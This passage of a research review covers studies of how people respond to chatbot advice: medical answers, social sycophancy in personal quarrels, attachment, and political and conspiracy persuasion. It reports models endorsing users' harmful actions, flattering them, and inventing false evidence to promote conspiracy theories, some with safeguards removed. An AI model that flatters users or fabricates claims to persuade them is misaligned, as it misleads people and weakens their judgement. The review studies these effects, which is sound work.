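| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The acceptance rates in the first row are 95% for the better AI answers and 87% for the worse ones, a gap of only eight points. People rated the low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers, though the differences were not significant. None of the differences in willingness to follow the advice were significant either.

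Style may explain part of this. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or readability score, but participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. Some of the doctors' answers were full of typing errors, and one repeated the patient's question before answering it, faults that a readability formula doesn't measure.

The "low accuracy" category included doubtful answers as well as false ones, because it covered any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse. The ratings may also have been too harsh. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians rate the answers without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the trust that seemed misplaced may therefore have been reasonable.

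Another of their experiments kept the text the same and changed only the stated author. The 100 participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI", but the label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. This suggests that readers could partly tell which answers were weaker, even if their overall ratings barely showed it.

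### Good answers that users never received or used

Right answers can also fail to persuade users, or never reach them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to work through as if they were at home. In one, a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

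One group each used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and a fourth group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot chose the best action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

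The conversations show where the information was lost. This table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and these models evidently didn't ask enough.

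The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, between the models' suggestions and users' final answers, was larger. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most about half of those conversations led to a final answer that included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

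### Why accuracy scores missed the problem

An exam question leaves out both steps at which these users lost information, because it already contains the details needed to answer it and the score depends only on the model's choice. Bean and colleagues compared users' results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

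Replacing the users with a language model that played the patient didn't solve this. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were also unrelated to people's scores, so they didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. Perhaps a language model describes symptoms more completely than a worried person would, and takes up suggestions more consistently.

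The 94.9% figure is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction, because the models had a complete description written by doctors. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might try harder, or be too frightened to think clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues warn that higher exam scores might only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and what its users learn from it.

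The researchers didn't vary style, so their experiment can't show whether a clearer presentation would have led users to accept more of the right suggestions. Simply making the chatbots more persuasive would be a poor remedy, because about two thirds of the conditions they suggested were wrong. If users had become equally more willing to accept right and wrong suggestions, they would have added nearly two wrong conditions for each right one.

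## Tone, agreement and attachment in personal conversations

The experiments on whether users believe wrong answers all needed an answer key, but many questions that people bring to chatbots don't have one. Nobody can look up whether a man owes his sister-in-law an apology, so researchers can't count how many right and wrong answers he accepts. They can still measure whether a chatbot sides with its users more readily than other people would, and how that affects users' judgement of themselves, their conduct towards others and their attachment to the chatbot.

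### What replaces accuracy

The main study of this kind is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. Three of the researchers also devised the human-likeness score HumT. The paper uses the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, point of view and self-image. Ibrahim and colleagues measured something different, agreement with false factual beliefs. A chatbot can even be socially sycophantic while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

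With no facts to check against, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgements of three kinds:

- **Advice questions.** They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a popular reply from the website Reddit. The standard is how often these people approved of what the questioner had done or planned.
- **Quarrels.** They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the writer was.
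- **Harmful actions.** They gathered 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Here the standard is that a chatbot shouldn't approve.

GPT-4o labelled the replies to the advice questions and harmful statements. The researchers then calculated an action endorsement rate:

Rate = openly approving replies / (openly approving + openly disapproving replies)

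For the quarrels, the models only had to classify the writer as in the wrong or not, and on average they cleared the writer in 51% of cases. They endorsed harmful actions 47% of the time on average, with rates from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

The human rate is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, so comparing it with the models' 51% doesn't by itself show a bias towards users. A model that answered at random would score 50%. To distinguish bias from unreliability, we would also need the models' verdicts on writers whom the community had cleared.

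### "49% more often than humans"

The best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's view, which makes the figure a relative increase. On the advice questions, humans affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time, so a 49% relative increase would put the models at about 58%.

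The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports rates for individual models ranging from 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate, the figure the *Science* article gives for the advice questions, so the "49%" must mean percentage points. In relative terms, the models' rate was more than double the human one.

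The rate also leaves out most of the replies, because most neither approved nor disapproved openly. The preprint's counts show how all the replies to the advice questions divide up:

| Who replied | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
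| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

All 11 models openly disapproved less often than people did, in 2% to 7% of replies compared with 19%. Some models also approved much more often than people. Mistral-7B gave little praise and approved slightly less often than people, but it objected so rarely that its endorsement rate was still 77%.

The "neither" column is the least certain. It includes both replies that take no position and replies that imply approval, for instance by helping with a plan without questioning it. When two students labelled a sample of replies, they agreed on 84% of those that were openly approving or disapproving, but on only 49% when they used all four labels.

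### Scoring endorsement without penalising kindness

An automatic scorer can also misclassify a kind reply as an endorsement. *FIGS* (2026) tests for this with 50 pairs of replies to requests for advice or support. The replies in each pair share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one ends with the conclusion the facts support and the other endorses what the user did. A scorer that measures endorsement should flag only the second reply, while one that measures warmth will score both the same.

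The test's developers also found that ELEPHANT, an earlier test of social sycophancy, wrongly flagged some warm replies as sycophantic. One assured the user that they weren't malicious, but still criticized them for promising someone a job without a written offer, which it said had "created real harm".

Human readers can also distinguish several parts of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. Readers rated a highly sycophantic chatbot above a less sycophantic one by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but only 0.46 for excitement.

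### One quarrel, four replies

In study 2a, Cheng and colleagues then tested how endorsement and tone affect users. They used four forum posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the community but not according to GPT-4o. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his parents and siblings at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. She finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas.

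The researchers kept GPT-4o's own reply as the endorsing version. They had GPT-4o write a critical version in the same style, using the arguments of a Reddit user who had found the man at fault. Finally, it rewrote both replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend. These extracts come from the four replies to the man:

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsing** | "You handled the situation as cautiously as possible, given the context" | "you shouldn't beat yourself up for wanting to share your happiness" |
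| **Critical** | "Your actions were poorly thought out" | "It could've been kinder to wait" |

Each of the 804 American participants imagined having written one of the posts, then read one of the four replies. They wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, putting things right or changing their behaviour. They also rated the reply's quality, their trust in the AI and how likely they were to use it again.

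Endorsing replies raised participants' sense of being in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale, from roughly 3.3 to 5.3, and made them less willing to make amends. They also seem to have affected what participants wrote. Of the messages the researchers analysed, 75% of those written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after an endorsing one.

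Tone had no significant effect on either judgement. The table gives the preprint's estimates in scale points. The middle column adds the published interaction term to the effect for plain replies:

| Outcome | Effect of endorsement, plain replies | Effect of endorsement, warm replies | Effect of warmth, critical replies (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 | +0.15 (−0.16 to 0.47) |
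| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.55 | +0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 | +0.26 (−0.07 to 0.59) |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 | +0.23 (−0.17 to 0.63) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 | +0.16 (−0.16 to 0.48) |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | −0.02 | +0.41 (0.04 to 0.78) |

The last row contains the one interaction that stayed significant in the *Science* article after a correction for testing many outcomes. Among plain replies, participants had more trust in the morals of an AI that endorsed them. Among warm replies, they trusted the friendly critic about as much as the friendly flatterer. (The article gives the interaction as −0.57, while the preprint gives −0.63 and reports −0.57 for the likelihood of using the AI again, so one of them may have printed the wrong number.)

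Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, described in the first section, found a similar pattern. Agreement made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic but made a complimentary one seem less authentic. Perhaps praise and agreement together make people suspicious, while kindness makes criticism seem well meant. Neither experiment tested these explanations, and both interaction effects were only modestly significant.

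### Does tone make no difference?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes of style are "unlikely to be effective as interventions". Their data support this if the aim is to stop an endorsing reply from misleading people about a quarrel, because a cooler tone barely reduced the effect of endorsement.

Tone may still affect judgement, even though the result was not significant. The confidence interval for its effect on how far people felt they were in the right runs up to 0.47 points, so a warm tone could have almost a quarter of the effect of endorsement and the experiment might still have missed it. The interactions between tone and endorsement are even less certain. For making amends, the interval runs from −0.65 to 0.22, so warmth could make an endorsing reply about 50% more harmful. The experiment does show that tone mattered much less than endorsement to how people judged themselves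 after reading one message.

The plain and warm replies also differed slightly in substance. The plain critical reply told the man that such insensitivity probably helped explain why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The warm version left this out and added that he probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. Softer criticism might leave people feeling more in the right, so any effect of the friendly tone itself is hard to isolate.

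Another limitation is that every reply took a side. Without a neutral reply for comparison, it is unclear whether the two-point gap arose because endorsement raised people's opinion of themselves, because criticism lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often take replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. This is also a reason to suspect that the models' many non-committal replies have some effect.

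In study 2b, researchers showed 801 people the plain replies and told them that the writer was either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the writer more and rated the same text more highly when it was attributed to a person, but the label didn't significantly change how much endorsement swayed them. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Telling users that a reply comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them, and might do harm if they think of AI as impartial.

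### A conversation about a real quarrel

People may react differently when the quarrel is their own. In study 3, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers gave one version hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and told the other to treat them as the opposite. They tried to keep the tone the same by telling both versions to remain polite, respectful and empathetic.

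The effects were in the same direction as in study 2a, but smaller:

| Outcome | Endorsing version compared with critical version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.61 | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.45 | +9% |

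The effect on making amends may be partly because the endorsing version hardly discussed the other person. It invited the user to consider that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical version did so much more often. This is a difference in substance, and a developer could change it without making the chatbot scold anyone.

The endorsing version wasn't unusually flattering. Given the same conversations without special instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often.

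The critical version is a poor model of good advice, though. The researchers instructed it to find the user at fault whatever had happened, and they deliberately asked participants about disputes in which either side might have a case. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. For them, being less willing to apologise could be better, and the researchers can't separate them from the participants who did owe an apology. The vignettes in studies 2a and 2b at least had a community verdict as a standard.

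In written comments, 7% of participants who talked to the endorsing version of the AI and 8% of those who talked to the critical version described it as objective, unbiased or something similar. Yet each version's stance was fixed before the conversation began. High fairness ratings are therefore a poor way to check for social sycophancy.

### Which people should a chatbot resemble?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University discussed the study in a letter published in *Science* in July, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to the extracts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng accepts that the problem is real but doubts the human standard, because popular forum comments may not resemble what people say to each other in ordinary life, where they also flatter one another. Meng also warns that less sycophancy could mean less perceived empathy, which is part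 of what attracts people to chatbots.

The objection matters because the standard is what replaces accuracy here. A stranger on Reddit can be harsh at no cost, while a friend has a relationship to protect. If friends endorse people 70% of the time, the models' 87% looks much less extreme than it does next to 39%. (The 70% is invented.)

In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single standard fits, since people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. They defend the comparison with uninvolved strangers, arguing that many users expect a neutral outside view. Their results held when they used paid crowd workers instead of the forum, but they leave open whether close friends would differ more or less from the models.

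Cheng and colleagues, as quoted by Simanaitis, also say that a warm, friendly style "does not account for the observed effects" of sycophancy. This claim is narrower than saying tone has no effect, and study 2a supports it well. The study also offers some reassurance about Meng's fear of losing empathy, because participants had no less moral trust in the friendly, critical chatbot than in the friendly, flattering one.

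### From intentions to decisions

Apart from the messages, these experiments measured what people said they would do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such answers. Participants rated an AI adviser as more sycophantic than a human one, 5.68 against 4.81, but still preferred the AI's advice. Neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices had real consequences for them. Their confidence in their decisions didn't differ significantly either, averaging 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 with no advice.

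Sycophantic advice may also contain enough information to be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. Those who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after consulting the AI, even though its advice was sycophantic. If flattery simply reinforced what people already wanted, they should have moved further apart. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced this convergence. The researchers conclude that people allow for a typical amount of flattery but don't fully adjust when the amount increases.

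They also found no sign that market forces are pushing AI towards more sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues expect such pressure because people rated the endorsing AI higher and were more willing to use it again. Those ratings create an incentive, but companies also have reasons to resist it, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The two sets of results are compatible. Someone choosing between two options can use the facts in a flattering reply and discount the praise. Someone describing a quarrel is mostly asking for a verdict, and the chatbot hears only one side, so a flattering reply contains little useful information beyond the flattery.

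### Conversations over several weeks

Attachment takes longer to develop than an opinion about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) includes a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who discussed relationships, everyday habits and other personal topics. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The neutral group provides a comparison that study 2a lacked.

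Most people would rather ask a close friend or relative for advice than a chatbot. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic AI for advice as to ask a close friend or relative. The effect is small, at 0.19 standard deviations, but criticism can't explain it because the comparison was with a neutral chatbot rather than a disapproving one.

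Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of the link between sycophancy and this shift, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. They are also only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel understood. Greater certainty didn't account for the link. In the quarrels, by contrast, the clearest effect of endorsement was to make people surer that they were right.

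If dependence grows from feeling understood, tone could matter for attachment even though it hardly affected judgement. But style is not the only way a chatbot can make people feel understood. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied warmth and personal context separately. Answers fitted to the user's situation seemed warmer, even when they were worded neutrally.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied attachment directly by varying the chatbot's manner. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of activity along this direction, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold, formal and distant to warm, sociable and eager for a relationship. They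 randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants discussed either emotional or political topics with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

The effects depended both on how strongly the model sought a relationship and on how long people had been using it. This is compatible with study 2a, where participants saw one of two tones, once, in a message about an imaginary quarrel. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent between 100 and 200 minutes with a chatbot over the month, and the researchers examined their relationship with it rather than their verdict on a dispute. A person could grow attached to a warm chatbot without its tone changing how they judge a quarrel with a sister.

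Relationship-seeking, too, involves both style and factual accuracy. A chatbot that tells a user it has missed them is making a claim about itself, much like the one that gave its age as 30. An experiment lasting several weeks could vary friendly wording, claims of friendship and endorsement of the user separately to show which of them makes people depend on a chatbot.

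## Facts and falsehoods in persuasive conversations

Political questions have no agreed answers, but a fact-checker can test the claims a chatbot makes when it argues for a policy such as Britain's target of net zero carbon emissions by 2050. Researchers can therefore use the same conversation to measure how far the chatbot moved someone's opinion and how many of its claims were true.

### How the largest study measured both

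The largest study to do this is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Each experiment had the same basic design:

1. British adults answered three questions about a policy on scales from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported it and whether it would have good consequences.
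2. They exchanged between two and ten messages with a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a particular position. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats or office work.
3. They answered the three questions again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers, adjusted for their initial answers. If the final answers average 60 among people who discussed the policy and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points.

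To score accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o list the 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages by hand. The automatic claim counts correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.87, and the accuracy scores at 0.84. The fact-checkers' own ratings correlated less with each other, at 0.78 for claim counts and 0.67 for accuracy, so one could hardly expect the program to do better. However, the researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A correlation also can't detect a constant bias, such as scoring every message ten points too high.

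### Information density

The researchers randomly gave the chatbots one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence were the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, did worse than those given this basic instruction.

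The instruction to use facts also produced the most checkable claims, true or false. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density, the number of such claims in a message or conversation, explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, which combined different models, instructions and kinds of training. Among models post-trained by their developers, with or without further training, the figure was 75%. Both percentages describe differences between conditions, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

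Information density is hard to classify as style or substance. Adding a claim changes what a message says, which is a matter of substance. But counting claims, like counting bullet points or citations, doesn't measure whether they are true. To a reader who can't check them, a message with 20 claims about immigration looks well evidenced whether or not the claims are true.

Later experiments suggest that readers respond to the number of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against champion debaters. The chatbots wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and were more persuasive even after the debaters had practised against them. When the researchers limited a chatbot to messages of human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over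 the coached debaters disappeared.

The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Two other findings suggest that the number of claims did. It was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points, but it lowered their sense of being understood by only 7.

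The same participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### When persuasion rose and accuracy fell

In the *Science* study, several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive also made it less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

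Changes to the models themselves had more varied effects, shown here in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with a reward model choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
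| Ten times the computing power in initial training, with the same later training | +1.8 | +5.0 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. The last row shows that it isn't inevitable, because larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when the researchers gave every model the same later training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports another exception, in which 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's 12,681 claims scored above 50.

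To estimate the combined effect of everything that increased persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. People in the selected conversations therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as usual (roughly 16 rather than five) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (roughly seven rather than one). Neither the percentage of inaccurate claims nor the number of accurate claims would show both increases.

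### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they can conclude that telling a model to use facts made it both more persuasive and less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded anyone. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of true ones and add false ones, while readers may be responding to the number of claims and would have been just as persuaded by 25 true ones.

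The researchers tested this by instructing one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of the model's claims that were accurate fell only from about 75% to 73%.

The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims. In all four analyses, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01. This does not show that false claims were useless, because the conditions also differed in other ways. For example, a model that makes more mistakes may also argue less well.

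The 2026 experiments with debaters had slightly different results. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only true claims persuaded, the number of accurate claims should have explained more of the variation than the total. The gap is modest evidence that false claims also persuade, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts largely rise and fall together. Neither study found that false claims persuade better than true ones, but their results differ on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones.

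### Removing the evidence from a debunking conversation

Experiments on conspiracy theories test the role of evidence more directly, because researchers can take the evidence out. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. The experiment had eight arms, each with a different version of the conversation. Belief still fell when:

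- participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds;
- they had instructions to debate it;
- the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade;
- its messages were concise.

The effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly said it was because of the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

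This is good evidence that the facts were necessary and that the manner mattered much less, but with about 160 people per arm, the experiment could have missed small effects of manner. Similarly, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, among 955 people, debunking worked about equally well whether the chatbot was introduced as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether or not it had a human-like tone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, what the chatbot endorsed also mattered far more than how warmly it did so.

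The success of the concise version seems to conflict with the finding that making more claims is more persuasive. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific reasons that a short reply can rebut, whereas a policy such as net zero has many considerations on each side. A longer list may therefore be more likely to include one that matters to the reader.

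### Conspiracy theories only a few days old

If debunking depends on evidence, it should fail when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within 11 days of each event, people who suspected a conspiracy talked to a debunking chatbot, read a list of the known facts, or chatted with an AI about something else.

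The debunking chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat and by about 6 compared with the list of facts, so the facts alone did little. The chatbot may have done better than the list because of its manner, or because a conversation can address a person's own reasons for believing something, which a list can't.

The chatbot also argued differently when fewer facts were known. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, asked questions and recommended credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more was known, its approach was closer to the usual one. "We don't know yet" can be an accurate and useful claim, but an automatic checker that looks for supporting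 sources may have trouble scoring it.

The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations slightly lowered belief in conspiracy theories generally, but had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting a few weeks later.

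### Arguing for a conspiracy, with and without the truth

The same methods can spread false beliefs. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Automatic fact-checking rated 91% of these theories false.

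The first two experiments allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, once with its safeguards removed and once in its standard form. The third told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, and what share of the claims supporting the chatbot's side were false:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: shift | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing against: shift | Arguing against: false claims |
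|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 26.5% | 12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 22.8% | 12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.0 | 4.0% |

A claim counted as false here if it scored below 40, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in the *Science* study.

Without the truthfulness instruction, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found no sign that assistants persuade better when they argue for true answers. Adding the instruction reduced the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by almost two thirds, but reduced the effect of debunking them very little.

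Part of the loss came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of the standard version's effect. The comparison isn't a perfect experiment, because the researchers recruited the third group separately instead of randomly assigning people to a truthful or an unrestricted chatbot.

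The remaining effect shows how a chatbot can mislead with true statements. It can select suggestive facts and leave out the context. The reassuring honey answer, for example, included only how rarely honey causes botulism. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbot's arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

A fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026, again with permission to invent evidence:

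| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so developers can evidently build a model that resists such requests. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims changed people's beliefs the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

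Correcting the false claims reversed the damage, at least straight away. In the first experiment, participants learned that the AI might have misled them and then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the claims. Their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction this quick and thorough.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. After a debunking conversation, the share who said they would post something supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting it, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were imaginary, so these results show only what people intended to post.

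### Equal persuasion, different information

Standard GPT-4o moved people about 12 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 13 when it argued against one. But 23% of its supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory, compared with 5% when it argued against it. Measuring only persuasion would miss this difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, arguing on the same side, raised belief by similar amounts, but Grok 4's share of false claims was twice as high.

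Users' own ratings are a poor substitute for this score. In the first two experiments, participants thought the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories gave them more new information and better arguments than the one that debunked them, and they rated the two about equally unbiased. (When the researchers pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot had the better ratings overall.)

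Scoring each claim for accuracy doesn't show whether the conclusion is right. The truthful version of GPT-4o made few false claims when it promoted conspiracy theories, yet it left people slightly more convinced of theories that were mostly false. Researchers can also check whether a conspiracy theory is true, but they can't check a conclusion about net zero in the same way.

These experiments also measured what people read and how their opinions changed, but not which claims they remembered. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the chatbots' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Belief in the false claims might have faded too, or participants might have kept believing them after forgetting which side the claims supported. Asking participants about individual claims some weeks later would help show which happened.

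## Evidence from chatbots in public use

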